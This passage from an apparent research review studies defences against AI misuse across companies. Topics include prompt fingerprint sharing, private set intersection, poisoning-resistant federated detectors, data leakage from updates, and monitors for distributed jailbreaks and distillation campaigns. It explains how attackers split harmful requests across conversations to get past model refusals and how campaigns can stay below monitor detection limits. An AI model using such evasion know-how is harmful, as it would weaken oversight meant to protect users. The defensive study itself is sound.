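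A second experiment, closer to real use, ranked the entries in a log instead of applying a threshold. The researchers hid attacks among real chatbot prompts and searched for a paraphrase of each one. In a log of 100,000 entries, BinaryShield ranked the right entry first in 79.2% of searches, compared with 85.3% for ordinary embeddings. It ranked the right entry in the top five in 92.9% of searches, compared with 96.5% for embeddings. Growing the log from 10,000 to 100,000 entries lowered BinaryShield's first-place rate by only about two percentage points.

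An analyst could realistically check five candidates. But every search in this experiment had a correct entry to find, while most real searches might have none. The best match would then be a harmless prompt, and the experiment does not measure how often an analyst could recognize that it was harmless.

BinaryShield was also faster, searching the 100,000 entries for 968 attacks in 0.38 seconds, compared with 14.5 seconds for ordinary embeddings. Its fingerprints took up a sixty-fourth of the space. A service could therefore keep months of fingerprints and search them whenever another service reports a new attack.

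The biggest uncertainty is how well the results carry over to human attackers, since a language model wrote all the variants. To check that the variants still resembled attacks, the researchers ran 500 originals and their paraphrases through Microsoft's own attack filter, which flagged 80.4% of the originals and 78.0% of the paraphrases. The paraphrases therefore still looked suspicious, but the test didn't check whether they still worked. An attacker who knew about the fingerprints could also spread an attack over several messages, each with a different fingerprint from the original.

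Another limit is that BinaryShield does nothing until a local detector flags an attack, and this filter missed about a fifth of them. If its misses were independent of the search errors, about 64% of attacks on one service would lead an analyst straight to a variant in another service's log. Sharing still helps because once one service recognises an attack, the others can find it in logs that their own detectors had passed as harmless.

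### How much privacy the noise provides

Gill and colleagues say the random flips formally guarantee differential privacy, which limits how much one record, here a whole prompt, can change the probability of any output. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) explains that when people add noise to their own data before sharing it, as they do here, the guarantee has to cover any two possible inputs, however different.

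In BinaryShield, however, α is the budget for a single bit. The fingerprints of two prompts can differ in every bit, and the budgets add up, so the worst-case ε for a whole fingerprint is 768α.

| α | Bits flipped, of 768 | Worst-case ε for the fingerprint | F1 on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 336 | 192 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 207 | 768 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 1,152 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 92 | 1,536 | 0.94 |
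| 3 | 36 | 2,304 | 0.95 |

An ε of 1,536 allows one prompt to be e^1536 times more likely than another to produce a given fingerprint, which is no practical limit. Even the noisiest setting in the table has an ε of 192, and it is useless for detection. BinaryShield's F1 there is 0.65, slightly worse than the 0.67 that calling every pair a match would give in this test.

For the whole fingerprint to have an ε of 1, α would have to be about 0.0013. On average, 383.7 of the 768 bits would then flip, compared with 384 if BinaryShield set every bit at random. Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, found the same problem with 256-bit codes for document search. Randomised response with a total ε of 16 flipped 46.1% of the bits, and search quality fell to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

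The noise does make prompts with nearly identical codes somewhat harder to tell apart. If the codes differ in m bits, the bound is mα instead of 768α. Suppose someone knows that a fingerprint came from one of two prompts and has to guess which. At α = 2, the best guess is right 88% of the time if the codes differ in one bit, and 99.8% of the time if they differ in ten. The sender can therefore plausibly deny a small detail of the prompt, but not its subject.

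A recipient can also use a fingerprint to test a guess about what someone asked. Suppose a detector wrongly flags a question about a rare illness, and a recipient suspects that somebody asked it. The recipient can compute the question's code and compare it with the fingerprint. If the guess is right, the two will differ in about 92 bits, give or take 9, far fewer than unrelated codes would. The fingerprint does not name the person who asked, but the design also attaches details such as the region and the tools used, which could narrow down who it was. No choice of α fully prevents this, because confirming a guess and finding a match are the same operation.

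Repeated reports weaken the protection further. If a service sends five fingerprints of the same prompt, each with fresh noise, a recipient can take a majority vote on each bit and reduce the expected number of wrong bits from 92 to about 11. The service could prevent this by creating one noisy fingerprint per prompt and reusing it.

Reconstructing a prompt that the recipient cannot guess is harder. Seputis and colleagues found that rounding each number in an embedding to 8 bits greatly weakened the standard attack. On one dataset, the similarity between the original and recovered texts fell from 59 to 19 on a scale of 0 to 100, with no loss of search quality. BinaryShield rounds each number to a single bit, which discards much more information.

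But those attackers did not adapt to the rounding, and adapting can make an attack much more effective. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained an attack to remove random noise from embeddings before reconstructing the text. On the same kind of similarity measure, it scored about two and a half times as high as an attack without that step. Gill and colleagues did not test any reconstruction attack, so it is unclear how much text someone could recover from a BinaryShield fingerprint.

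This matters less inside one company. Gill and colleagues assume that attackers can send prompts but never see fingerprints, and all the services belong to one organisation with its own rules for staff. In a federation of competing developers, every member would collect fingerprints of its rivals' traffic and could study them for years.

Hua and colleagues offer a possible design for less trusting parties. Their system adds noise to a query's embedding before rounding it to bits. It uses the noisy code only to pick a shortlist of up to 3,000 documents, which it then scores under encryption. Search quality was 0.54 with the same nominal ε of 16, but that guarantee covers only queries with similar meanings, so it hides a query's details but not its topic. A developer might use something similar to ask whether another company had seen a similar prompt, although Hua and colleagues tested document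 search, not threat reports.

### Matching identifiers without revealing the rest

Companies can compare exact identifiers, such as card numbers, using private set intersection, which shows them the items their lists share and hides the others. Ordinary hashes would not hide the unshared items, because a recipient could hash every possible entry, such as all of the about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, and look for matches.

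Two companies can each scramble the items with a secret key. Company A turns an item x into a number H(x) and sends H(x)^a, where a is A's secret. Company B raises that to its secret power b, giving H(x)^(ab). B's items go through the same two steps in the opposite order, so an item on both lists ends up as the same number. The companies use a form of arithmetic in which it is impractical to work out a secret power from the result. Neither company can produce the final numbers alone, so neither can test every possible address by itself.

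When many companies compare data, even a match between two of them may reveal too much, such as that an ordinary customer of one also uses a competitor. Over-threshold private set intersection reveals an item only if at least t of the N parties hold it. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) made this fast enough for large network logs.

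A toy version with three developers and t = 3 shows how it works. The developers share a secret key that they keep from the aggregator, the party that looks for matches. For each suspicious card, a developer uses the key to compute two numbers, c₁ and c₂, which come out the same for the same card at every developer. Developer i then sends the aggregator one share:

share(i) = c₁ · i + c₂ · i² (keeping the remainder after division by 101)

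Suppose all three hold a card with c₁ = 5 and c₂ = 2. Their shares are 7, 18 and 33. The aggregator computes

3 × 7 − 3 × 18 + 33 = 0

When all three developers hold the same card, their shares lie on one curve that is zero at i = 0. The sum calculates the curve's value at that point, so a result of zero signals a match. If developer 3 holds a different card, with c₁ = 4 and c₂ = 7, its share is 75 and the sum is 42. The aggregator then learns nothing about the card that developers 1 and 2 have in common, because 7 and 18 look like any other two numbers.

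When the aggregator finds a match, it tells each developer which of that developer's shares were in the match, and the developers look up the card. The aggregator never sees the card number. In the toy version, unrelated shares would give zero by chance about once in 101 tries. The real protocol replaces 101 with a prime of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

With long lists, the aggregator must also work out which shares to combine. Trying every combination would take far too long, and labelling the shares would reveal which companies have items in common below the threshold. Arpaci and colleagues have each party place its shares in a table, using the secret key to assign each item the same slot at every party. The aggregator then only compares shares in matching slots. The parties fill empty slots with random numbers. When two of a party's items are assigned the same slot, one is left out, so the parties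 repeat the process with 20 tables and different assignments, which brings the chance of missing a given match below one in a trillion.

### A week of Canadian network logs

Arpaci and colleagues tested the protocol on a week of logs from 54 institutions in CANARIE, a network for Canadian universities and research centres. Every hour, each institution listed the outside addresses that had started connections to its network. The protocol revealed addresses that appeared at three or more institutions.

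On average, 33 institutions took part each hour and the longest list had about 144,000 addresses. On a server with 80 processor cores, the aggregator took 170 seconds for an average hour and 438 seconds for the slowest, when 40 institutions took part. The best earlier method would have taken several days for an average hour. These times do not include the institutions' work in preparing their shares. The tables take up about 70 MB per institution for an average hour.

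Speed matters here because attackers move quickly. *An Approach for Detecting Multi-Institution Attacks*, by Zabarah, Naman and colleagues, reports that attackers in earlier CANARIE data had contacted 70% of their targets within 24 hours.

The evidence on detection also comes from that earlier study. Zabarah and colleagues inspected by hand 387 random addresses that had contacted at least three institutions and judged 369 to be malicious, a precision of 95%. This shows that few of the addresses flagged by the three-institution rule are false alarms. Arpaci and colleagues cite the 95% as the rule's recall, the share of attackers it catches, but this seems to be a mistake. The study did not measure recall, because nobody inspected a sample of addresses that had contacted only one or two institutions.

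Zabarah and colleagues also report results for a separate model, which predicts which addresses will go on to reach three institutions. Its recall is above 95% and its false-alarm rate is below 15%, but the researchers counted every address that reached three institutions as an attacker. The recall therefore measures only how well the model predicts which addresses will meet that criterion.

For this rule, private matching gives practically the same answer as CANARIE's current method of pooling the logs and counting, so the institutions could keep their logs apart. But Zabarah and colleagues also use the number of connections and their growth over time to rank attacks by severity and predict the next targets. The matching protocol doesn't reveal that information, so institutions would have to share more about the matched addresses afterwards to do the same.

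What each party can learn also depends on the version. In the fast version, if a member gave the aggregator the secret key, the aggregator could test every possible address against the members' tables. A slower version prevents this by dividing the key among several holders, but preparing shares takes roughly ten times as long. Both versions assume that members follow the protocol, so neither stops a member from listing addresses it has never seen. *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) describes a variant that tells one party who else holds each matched item. This would help an investigator know whom to call, but it would also reveal which competitors a customer uses.

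### Reused items and unlinked activity

The three-institution rule works because outsiders rarely have a good reason to start connections to several universities' internal machines. AI developers could not copy it directly, since many honest businesses buy models from three of them. A match would be meaningful only if the developers first narrowed their lists to accounts that already looked somewhat suspicious.

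The actor from the first section sends 600 requests an hour to each of three developers, below their alarm threshold of 1,000. If each developer listed the payment cards of accounts sending more than 500 requests an hour, the protocol would reveal any card on all three lists. Few honest customers would probably send that many requests to all three developers. The developers would have to agree on a format, because the same card number written with and without spaces would produce different shares. The protocol could not match BinaryShield's fingerprints, because the noise makes even two fingerprints of the same prompt differ.

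| What the actor does at several companies | Prompt fingerprints | Private matching of identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords a known jailbreak, with new accounts and cards | Often match, once one detector flags it | No match |
| Sends unrelated prompts but pays with one card | No match | Match, if enough companies list the card |
| Tries a new kind of attack that no detector flags | Nothing to share | Match only if the actor reuses an identifier and its accounts look suspicious for another reason |
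| Splits a job into ordinary-looking requests, with separate cards and addresses | Nothing to share | No match |

Linking the FortiGate intruder's accounts at two AI providers could have depended heavily on the intruder's habits. The intruder gave each provider a different kind of work, so the prompts may have had little in common. A shared network address or card could have linked the accounts, but AWS does not say whether the intruder reused either. The providers might also have been able to match the victims' internal machine names, if both had received the same names and each had already suspected its account enough to put them on its list.

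Matching therefore makes it harder to operate at several companies, because a careful actor needs a separate card, address and set of prompts for each. If the actor keeps all of these separate, the companies have no common item to compare. Only indirect evidence remains, such as accounts that are always active in the same minutes, and neither method looks for it.

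## Experiments with dishonest participants

Federated training and fingerprint matching both assume that the parties follow the rules, which a federation of AI companies could not count on. Its members would compete with one another, intruders could take over a member's systems, and a reseller might profit from the customers that the detector is meant to catch. A dishonest member could report innocent customers as hostile, or corrupt the shared detector so that it ignores certain attacks, a technique called poisoning. A member, or the coordinator that combines the updates, could also try to work out what the other parties' records contain.

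### Averages that resist outliers

Suppose five AI agent businesses train a shared detector, and each proposes a change to the weight on commands that touch passwords. Four honest businesses propose 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.4. A password thief controls the fifth, which proposes −8. The mean of the five proposals is −0.7, so one dishonest member can make the detector treat these commands as a sign of innocence.

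Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that a few extreme updates cannot move far. The median is the middle value, here 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.03. Krum keeps the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest n − f − 2 neighbours, where n is the number of parties and f is the number of attackers it should tolerate. With n = 5 and f = 1, that means two neighbours. The nearest neighbours of 1.3 are 1.4 and 1.0, so its score is

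0.1² + 0.3² = 0.10

The scores of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 are 0.29, 0.13 and 0.17, and the thief's score is about 158. Krum therefore adopts 1.3.

Real updates contain thousands or millions of numbers. Krum measures the distance between whole updates, while the median and trimmed mean treat each number separately. *SpectralKrum* (2025) warns that attackers can exploit this separate treatment by making changes that are small in each number but large in total.

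Zehra and colleagues tried Krum in FedMon, their detector for clusters of cloud servers. When one simulated cluster sent poisoned updates, accuracy fell with plain averaging but not with Krum, though they show this only in a chart. With just three clusters and one attacker, Krum's usual formula leaves no neighbours to compare each update with, so their setup must have differed from the standard one.

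In *PVBRF-ID*, Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues (2026) ran a much more thorough test. They divided public records of industrial network traffic among ten simulated sites and trained a small detector to tell normal traffic from 14 types of attack. The first three columns below show macro-F1, the average F1 score across the 15 classes. Multi-Krum averages several updates with low Krum scores instead of keeping just one.

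| Rule | No attack | Two sites send reversed updates | Three sites adapt to the defence | Success of a backdoor from two sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.706 | 0.091 | 0.046 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.690 | 0.650 | 0.597 | 5% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.690 | 0.686 | 0.693 | 40% |

Without attackers, federation worked well. Local-only detectors scored 0.536 and a pooled detector 0.716. But with plain averaging, two hostile sites made the shared detector far worse than those the sites could have trained alone. Multi-Krum prevented nearly all of this damage, but its score of 0.693 probably overstates its robustness, because the adaptive attackers had tailored their updates to a defence that Aljumaily and colleagues designed themselves and had not studied multi-Krum as closely.

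A backdoor makes a detector ignore attacks that carry a particular marker but otherwise leaves it working normally. The backdoor in this test succeeded every time against plain averaging but lowered macro-F1 only from 0.706 to 0.693. A federation that checked only overall accuracy would probably miss such a backdoor. Multi-Krum blocked it in some runs but not others.

### Poison in the training data

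An attacker can corrupt the shared detector without tampering with an update, by training on misleading records. For example, a reseller that earns money from a distillation campaign could include the campaign's requests in its "normal" traffic, and the detector would learn to accept them.

In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of poisoning on data from a water-treatment plant. They split the plant's records among ten parties, three of which mixed recordings of attacks or fabricated readings into their normal data. Plain averaging, the median and a limit on update size all let in every poisoned update. Under plain averaging, the detector's recall on the targeted attacks fell by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points, but its overall F1 did not fall.

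Krum rejected every poisoned update but still lost 9.2 points of recall. Because it keeps only one party's update each round, it discards most of what the honest parties have learned. The best of the seven rules limited the loss to between 1.4 and 2.0 points by comparing each update with one that the coordinator computed on its own clean data. A federation of AI companies would need a similar set of trusted examples and would have to agree on who supplies it.

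Nijsse and colleagues also checked the training data against physical rules, such as that a running pump must move water. When attackers adjusted their recordings to satisfy these rules, the check still removed 78% of the damage on average across five aggregation rules. A party can prove that its data pass the check without revealing them, using a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof. Each proof took 12 seconds to create and 0.29 seconds to verify. But it covers only a random sample of 32 records out of 1,024 and doesn't show that the party's update came from those records, so a party could prove that one dataset is clean and train on another. AI usage has no equivalent of these physical rules. Companies could check that an agent's tool calls match their results, but an attacker can invent consistent logs.

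### The honest outlier

If the thief in the five-party example is instead an honest business that has just suffered a new kind of password theft and proposes +6, the mean rises to 2.1, but the median and Krum both give 1.3. The robust rules discard the warning from the only member that has seen the new attack, just as they discarded the thief's −8.

Aljumaily and colleagues found the same thing in their tests. With no attackers present, multi-Krum accepted updates from the most typical third of sites 93.5% of the time, but from the least typical third only 40.7%. The unusual sites had examples of the rare attacks that the others most needed to learn about. Their own method avoids most of this bias by accepting any update that is not too large and whose direction is not too far from that of an update computed on clean, trusted examples. It accepted updates from both groups more than 99% of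 the time. But the trusted examples included all 15 classes, so the test does not show how the method would treat a site that had met an attack nobody else knew about.

Another option is to respond gradually. Janardhan, Karthick S and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gave each of ten simulated participants a trust score between 0 and 1, which affects its weight in the average. After each round,

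new trust = 0.7 × old trust + 0.3 × quality of this round's contribution

The quality score combines four measures, and a quarter of the score depends on how ordinary the update looks. One odd update can therefore lower trust by at most 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. The system quarantines a participant whose updates look odd two rounds in a row, which reduces that participant's weight to zero.

This system flagged every malicious update and 9.68% of honest updates from participants with skewed data. Across five runs, the final round gave 50 observations of honest participants with skewed data. In 15 of these, the system had quarantined the participant, four times for persistently odd updates and 11 times because the participant's self-reported scores differed too much from the coordinator's own calculation. In another 26, it reduced the participant's weight under a fairness rule unrelated to poisoning.

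Waiting for a second odd update before excluding a participant protects those that have only one bad round. It gives less protection to a business whose records contain a new type of attack, because those records will still be there in the next round. A person would have to examine such cases before the system excluded anyone.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whether the system improves security. The task was to predict people's incomes, and the simulated attack did almost no harm. Macro-F1 under attack was 0.7733 with the full system and 0.7734 with plain averaging. The checks took 174 milliseconds per round, compared with 4 milliseconds for plain averaging, which is a short delay for companies that retrain a detector every day or week.

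### False reports

A company might falsely accuse a customer to harm a rival or to hide its own failures. The effect depends on whether the parties exchange votes or measurements. In the earlier example with ten parties, seven yes votes were enough to flag an account, and an ordinary account had a 1.1% chance of being flagged. If one party always votes yes on a particular account, that chance rises to 2.6%, and with three such parties it reaches 13%. Exchanging measurements instead of votes catches more hostile accounts, but lets a dishonest party influence the result much more. A single invented measurement of 20 would push almost any account over the threshold for the sum, which is about 7.3. The parties could prevent this by capping each measurement.

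The three-institution matching rule offers similar protection. One dishonest institution cannot expose an address that nobody else has listed, but it can expose one that is already on two other lists by adding it to its own.

False labels can also enter a shared detector through training. In one test by Aljumaily and colleagues, two of the ten sites mislabelled all their records, marking normal traffic as an attack and most attacks as the wrong type. Under plain averaging, macro-F1 fell only from 0.706 to 0.673. In *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026), one of three parties flipped 60% of its labels. That party's own detector fell from 99.96% to 84.33% in accuracy, but the shared detector, which combines the parties' decision trees instead of averaging numbers, stayed stable.

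Robust rules may not help much here. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that if the parties' data are skewed enough and attackers can only falsify labels, no rule can improve on the plain mean's error by more than a constant factor. A federation might therefore do better to restrict what attackers can submit than to adopt a stricter rule. None of these tests measured how many innocent customers a detector would flag after training on false accusations, which is what customers would care about.

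When participants in the experiment by Janardhan and colleagues inflated their own scores, the coordinator caught all 250 false claims by recalculating the scores on trusted data. Without this step, it caught none. An accusation against a customer is harder to check than an inflated score because the evidence is in the accuser's own logs.

### What updates reveal

Even a coordinator that follows the protocol can learn a lot from the updates it receives. Aljumaily and colleagues used plain updates to estimate how common each type of traffic was at each site, and their estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true mix. A competitor running the server could use the same method to learn which kinds of misuse a developer faces.

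Under some conditions, a coordinator can recover participants' records from the updates they send. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, studied a small network that had just started training and had 1,000 neurons in its first layer. From the update for a single training step, they recovered 99.7% of the images in batches of 64, 94.7% in batches of 128 and 17.5% in batches of 256. With records from smartphone sensors, which look more like activity logs, they recovered all of a batch of 64 and 47.5% of a batch of 128. They did not test updates that combine many training steps, which federated averaging usually uses. The most unusual records leaked first, which matters for anomaly detection because unusual records are often the most sensitive.

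Large image models are much harder to attack. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a single image from an update under conditions that favoured the attacker. Of five modern models in their standard form, only one revealed recognisable structure, and a batch of two images was enough to protect that one too. These results do not cover text or tables of numbers, which usually make up AI usage logs.

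Text seems to leak more easily. Companies often adapt a language model by training only a small add-on, called an adapter, which makes their updates much smaller. *MineGrad* (2026) simulated a coordinator that still recovered text almost perfectly from adapter updates for the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

Sharing condensed summaries can reduce the risk. In *FedDyMem* (2025), parties share typical features of normal images. When they shared the raw features, an attacker could infer whether an image had been in the training data with an AUROC of 0.75. Condensing the features first lowered this to 0.53, close to random guessing. In *PROTEAN* (2025), parties share an average profile of each type of network attack, and the tested reconstruction attack recovered no more than those averages.

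Leakage affects whether projects go ahead. According to Valadi and colleagues, two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict hospital readmissions, but the project was not extended after the privacy regulator concluded that the model weights might expose patient data.

### Hiding updates, and checking them anyway

Secure aggregation lets a coordinator learn the total of the updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose parties A, B and C have updates of 5, 3 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one party adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers are 6 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 11 for B and C.

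A sends 5 + 6 + 2 = 13

B sends 3 − 6 + 11 = 8

C sends 4 − 2 − 11 = −9

The secret numbers cancel out, leaving a total of 12, the same as 5 + 3 + 4. Real systems draw the secret numbers from a huge range, so each message looks random.

The coordinator can no longer use the median or Krum, because both require the individual updates. If B sent a poisoned update, the coordinator would see only its effect on the total and could not tell who caused it.

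Secure aggregation also does not hide the total, which can reveal members' data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary member can subtract its own contribution from the shared update and recover other members' text from the rest. In tests on language models with 160 million, 410 million and 6 billion parameters, the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences word for word. In one test with the smallest model, four other members had trained on 32 short film-review sentences each, and the attack recovered 100 of the 128. Recovery fell towards zero when the total covered far more text. Limiting the size of the update made no difference, but every level of random noise tested stopped the attack. However, noise reduced accuracy in Iyer's experiment on agent records.

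Cryptography can restore some of the coordinator's ability to check for poisoning. In *Armadillo* (2025) and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), parties prove that their hidden updates stay within a size limit. This stops one party from overwhelming the average with a huge update, but an attacker can still push the average in a harmful direction while staying within the limit. When Aljumaily and colleagues checked only size, three adaptive attackers out of ten reduced macro-F1 to 0.039, no better than with plain averaging.

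Their own method also checks direction. Each site splits its update into two random-looking parts that add up to the original, as 5 might become 812 and −807, and sends one part to each of two servers. The servers jointly test the size and direction of the hidden update, and learn only whether it passes. Against the same three attackers, macro-F1 was 0.571, or 0.641 if the servers also shrank large updates. Multi-Krum scored 0.693 but requires access to every update. Despite these checks, the backdoor succeeded every time. Adding noise and stricter limits cut its success rate to 15%, but also lowered macro-F1 from 0.708 to 0.680 when there was no attack.

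The method needs about 19 times as much communication as plain averaging, and perhaps 27 times with the shrinking step. These figures are partly estimates, because the researchers simulated some of the cryptography. For their detector, which has only 2,319 parameters, the total was under 2 MB per round. If communication grew in proportion to the number of parameters, ten companies training a detector with 100 million parameters would exchange roughly 70 GB per round instead of 4 GB. The companies would also need two server operators they trusted never to combine their parts. When the researchers let the two servers collude, each site's traffic could be estimated as accurately as from plain updates.

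## Experiments on misuse spread over many accounts

Aside from the money-laundering trials, the federated detectors described so far look for anomalies in records that are complete at one party. An actor who divides work among many accounts may leave no anomalous record at any one party. Several studies from 2026 test detectors for this problem, but in these studies one company can see every account. Their results are a rough upper limit on what a federation could detect, because a detector that misses a campaign when one company's logs cover all the accounts is unlikely to find it when the accounts are spread across several companies that share less than their full logs.

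### What one user accumulates

Someone who wants help with a crime can ask for it in harmless-looking pieces, each in a new conversation. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how often this works. They tested nine models on two goals, a phishing kit and an incendiary weapon, with 20 attempts for each combination of model, goal and way of asking. An AI judge scored the answers against a checklist, and an attempt succeeded if its score passed 50%. The success rate was 18.7% when one request contained the whole task, 26% over several turns of one conversation and 37.4% over separate conversations. For some models, notably Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, splitting the task across conversations made no meaningful difference.

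Their detector, also called Magnet, keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained. Experts first list the capabilities that each kind of attack requires. After every conversation, a language model reads the AI's answers, ignoring the user's messages, and marks each capability as 1 if the answers provided it and 0 if not. The inventory V combines the marks from all n conversations:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

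Suppose an attack requires four capabilities, and a user's three conversations are marked 1000, 0010 and 1001, where each 1 is a capability the conversation provided. The user's combined inventory is 1011. A rule that flags users with three of the four capabilities would flag this user, although no single conversation provided more than two.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 cases. They report percentages, which match the following counts if half of the cases were attacks.

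| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | False alarms, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each conversation separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| Remembers the 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Most of the improvement comes from having any memory across conversations, since the second detector caught only five fewer attacks than Magnet. Magnet's advantage was clearer in a test designed to crowd important evidence out of a detector's memory, where its catch rate fell from 73% to 66% while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43%. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues had earlier found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that remembering each user's most suspicious prompts raised one monitor's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86, but that attacks could still often get past such monitors.

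Six false alarms in 168 cases is a rate of 3.6%, which would mean about 360,000 false alarms among 10 million users. The true number might be lower, because the harmless half of the test included failed attacks as well as ordinary conversations. But inventories never shrink, so the risk of a false alarm grows with use. If each of the four capabilities has a 0.5% chance of appearing in any given conversation with an honest user, about one such user in 2,200 would have at least three of the capabilities after ten conversations, and 17% would after 100. A company might need to let old entries expire, which would help attackers who spread their work over a long period.

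Magnet also depends on knowing which conversations belong to the same person. Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker keeps one user ID and leave attackers with several accounts to future work. They also do not test attackers who use several companies' models, but expect such attackers to succeed more often.

### Accounts that ask about the same things

To detect an actor using many accounts, a company can look for accounts whose requests seem related. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups related agent sessions from different accounts. Once a group is large enough, a language model assesses the sessions together to determine whether they form a campaign. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines a limit of this approach by holding the visible requests fixed and changing who is behind them. A monitor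 that sees only the requests has to treat one actor collecting pieces the same way as several strangers with similar interests.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tests how much a company can learn about distillation campaigns from requests alone. Khilar used WildChat, a public log of real ChatGPT conversations, and treated each scrambled network address as an account. In each test week, Khilar replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 campaign accounts, which together sent about 1,640 requests but were not unusually active individually.

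The most robust monitor works in four steps:

1. A language encoder turns each request into numbers, and the monitor combines these into a list of numbers, y, that describes the account's topics.
2. The monitor adjusts y for what users asked about in the previous four weeks, so that it shows only how the account differs from normal traffic.
3. For every pair of accounts a and b, the monitor calculates how closely these differences point in the same direction: (yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| |y_b|).
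4. It selects a group of accounts that agree strongly and raises an alarm if the group's topics are more unusually concentrated than those of nearly all groups in past weeks.

The third step helps against disguised campaigns. If one account differs from normal traffic by (4, 2) and a better-disguised one by (2, 1), their score is 1, the maximum, because the better disguise shrinks the difference without changing its direction.

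Khilar developed the monitor on earlier weeks and then ran it unchanged on 17 later ones.

| Activity added to the log | Share of tests flagged |
|---|---|
| Campaign using questions from a maths dataset | 100% |
| The same campaign, disguised | 57% |
| Campaign designed to be as close as possible to ordinary use | 4% |
| Ten honest accounts running a standard maths test | 100% |
| Three honest accounts running the same test | 34% |
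| None | 1.9% |

On data from the earlier weeks, monitors that checked one account at a time caught the maths campaign at most 1% of the time, so comparing accounts makes a large difference. But the monitor that compares accounts flagged ten honest testers as reliably as the campaign. It detects accounts that move together towards an unusual topic, whatever the reason, so a person has to review its alarms.

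The test was also easier than real monitoring, because campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts. A campaign of 50 accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. When Khilar lowered the share to 2.5% or less, no detector combined a low false-alarm rate with a high catch rate. When the history that the monitor used as its standard of normal behaviour already contained campaign traffic, its catch rate for the undisguised campaign fell from 98% to 32%.

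The monitor was much better at finding the rest of a campaign when some of its accounts were already known. When Khilar revealed 30% of a campaign's accounts, adding the accounts most similar to them brought the total identified to between 96% and 100% of the campaign, even among 10,000 accounts. However, Khilar also told the monitor how many accounts to look for, which an investigator would not usually know.

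### Campaigns that match ordinary use

Some campaigns are impossible to detect reliably from requests, however good the detector. Suppose groups of ordinary accounts that behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share π of weeks. Khilar shows that a detector with a false-alarm rate of at most α, here the share of campaign-free weeks that it flags, catches the campaign with probability at most

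α / π

The bound holds because a week with the campaign looks exactly like an ordinary week in which a lookalike group appears. If the detector flags a share q of the campaign weeks, it must also flag a share q of the lookalike weeks. Lookalike weeks make up a share π of all ordinary weeks, so the false-alarm rate is at least πq. Since the false-alarm rate can't exceed α, q is at most α/π.

With a false-alarm rate of 1% and lookalike groups in half of all weeks, no detector can catch the campaign more than 2% of the time. If lookalikes appear in one week in 20, the limit is 20%, and if they never appear, there is no limit. More computing power does not change these limits. A company can exceed them only by using another kind of evidence, such as payment records.

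An actor may also differ slightly from ordinary users, for example by asking about a useful topic a little more often. Let p be the share of ordinary requests on that topic and c the share in the campaign. When the two are close, each request provides evidence of about

(c − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

on average. Evidence from n requests adds up, and a detector needs a total of about ln(1/α). The number of extra requests on the topic that a campaign can make before reaching this total is therefore about

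m ≈ √(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

In Khilar's data, p, the share of ordinary users' requests that are on the topic, is 1.48%. A campaign making 1,640 requests a week sends 19,680 in twelve weeks, and about 291 of them would be on the topic if it behaved like ordinary users. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, m, the number of extra on-topic requests it could make, is about 51. A campaign with four times as many requests could make only twice as many extra ones, about 103, so their share of its traffic falls from 0.26% to 0.13%. This square-root law applies to a monitor that already knows which accounts to watch, and a monitor that has to find them first may miss more.

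Avoiding detection may also make a campaign less useful to the actor. Khilar trained a small AI model on the answers that each campaign would have collected from 3,000 requests. Before training, the model solved 3.5% of a set of school-level maths problems. The easily detected maths campaign raised this score by 10.4 percentage points, while the best campaign that escaped every detector raised it by 4.4 points.

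The evidence for this trade-off is limited. The test had 400 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 more correct answers, and Khilar ran the training only twice. In a similar test with another model that already had the skill, 100 requests were enough for nearly all of the benefit, and disguising them did not reduce it. Khilar did not simulate campaigns that forward real customers' requests, although companies have reported them. Such campaigns have a ready supply of ordinary-looking prompts and may be indistinguishable from other customers.

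### Accounts that take turns

Even if a campaign's requests look ordinary, the software that sends them can leave a pattern in their timing. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) links accounts using the times when each request arrives and its answer finishes. The pattern comes from the dispatcher, the part of the software that chooses an account for each request. Such software often runs a fixed number of workers, each of which waits for an answer before sending another request, so when one account goes idle, another tends to become busy soon afterwards.

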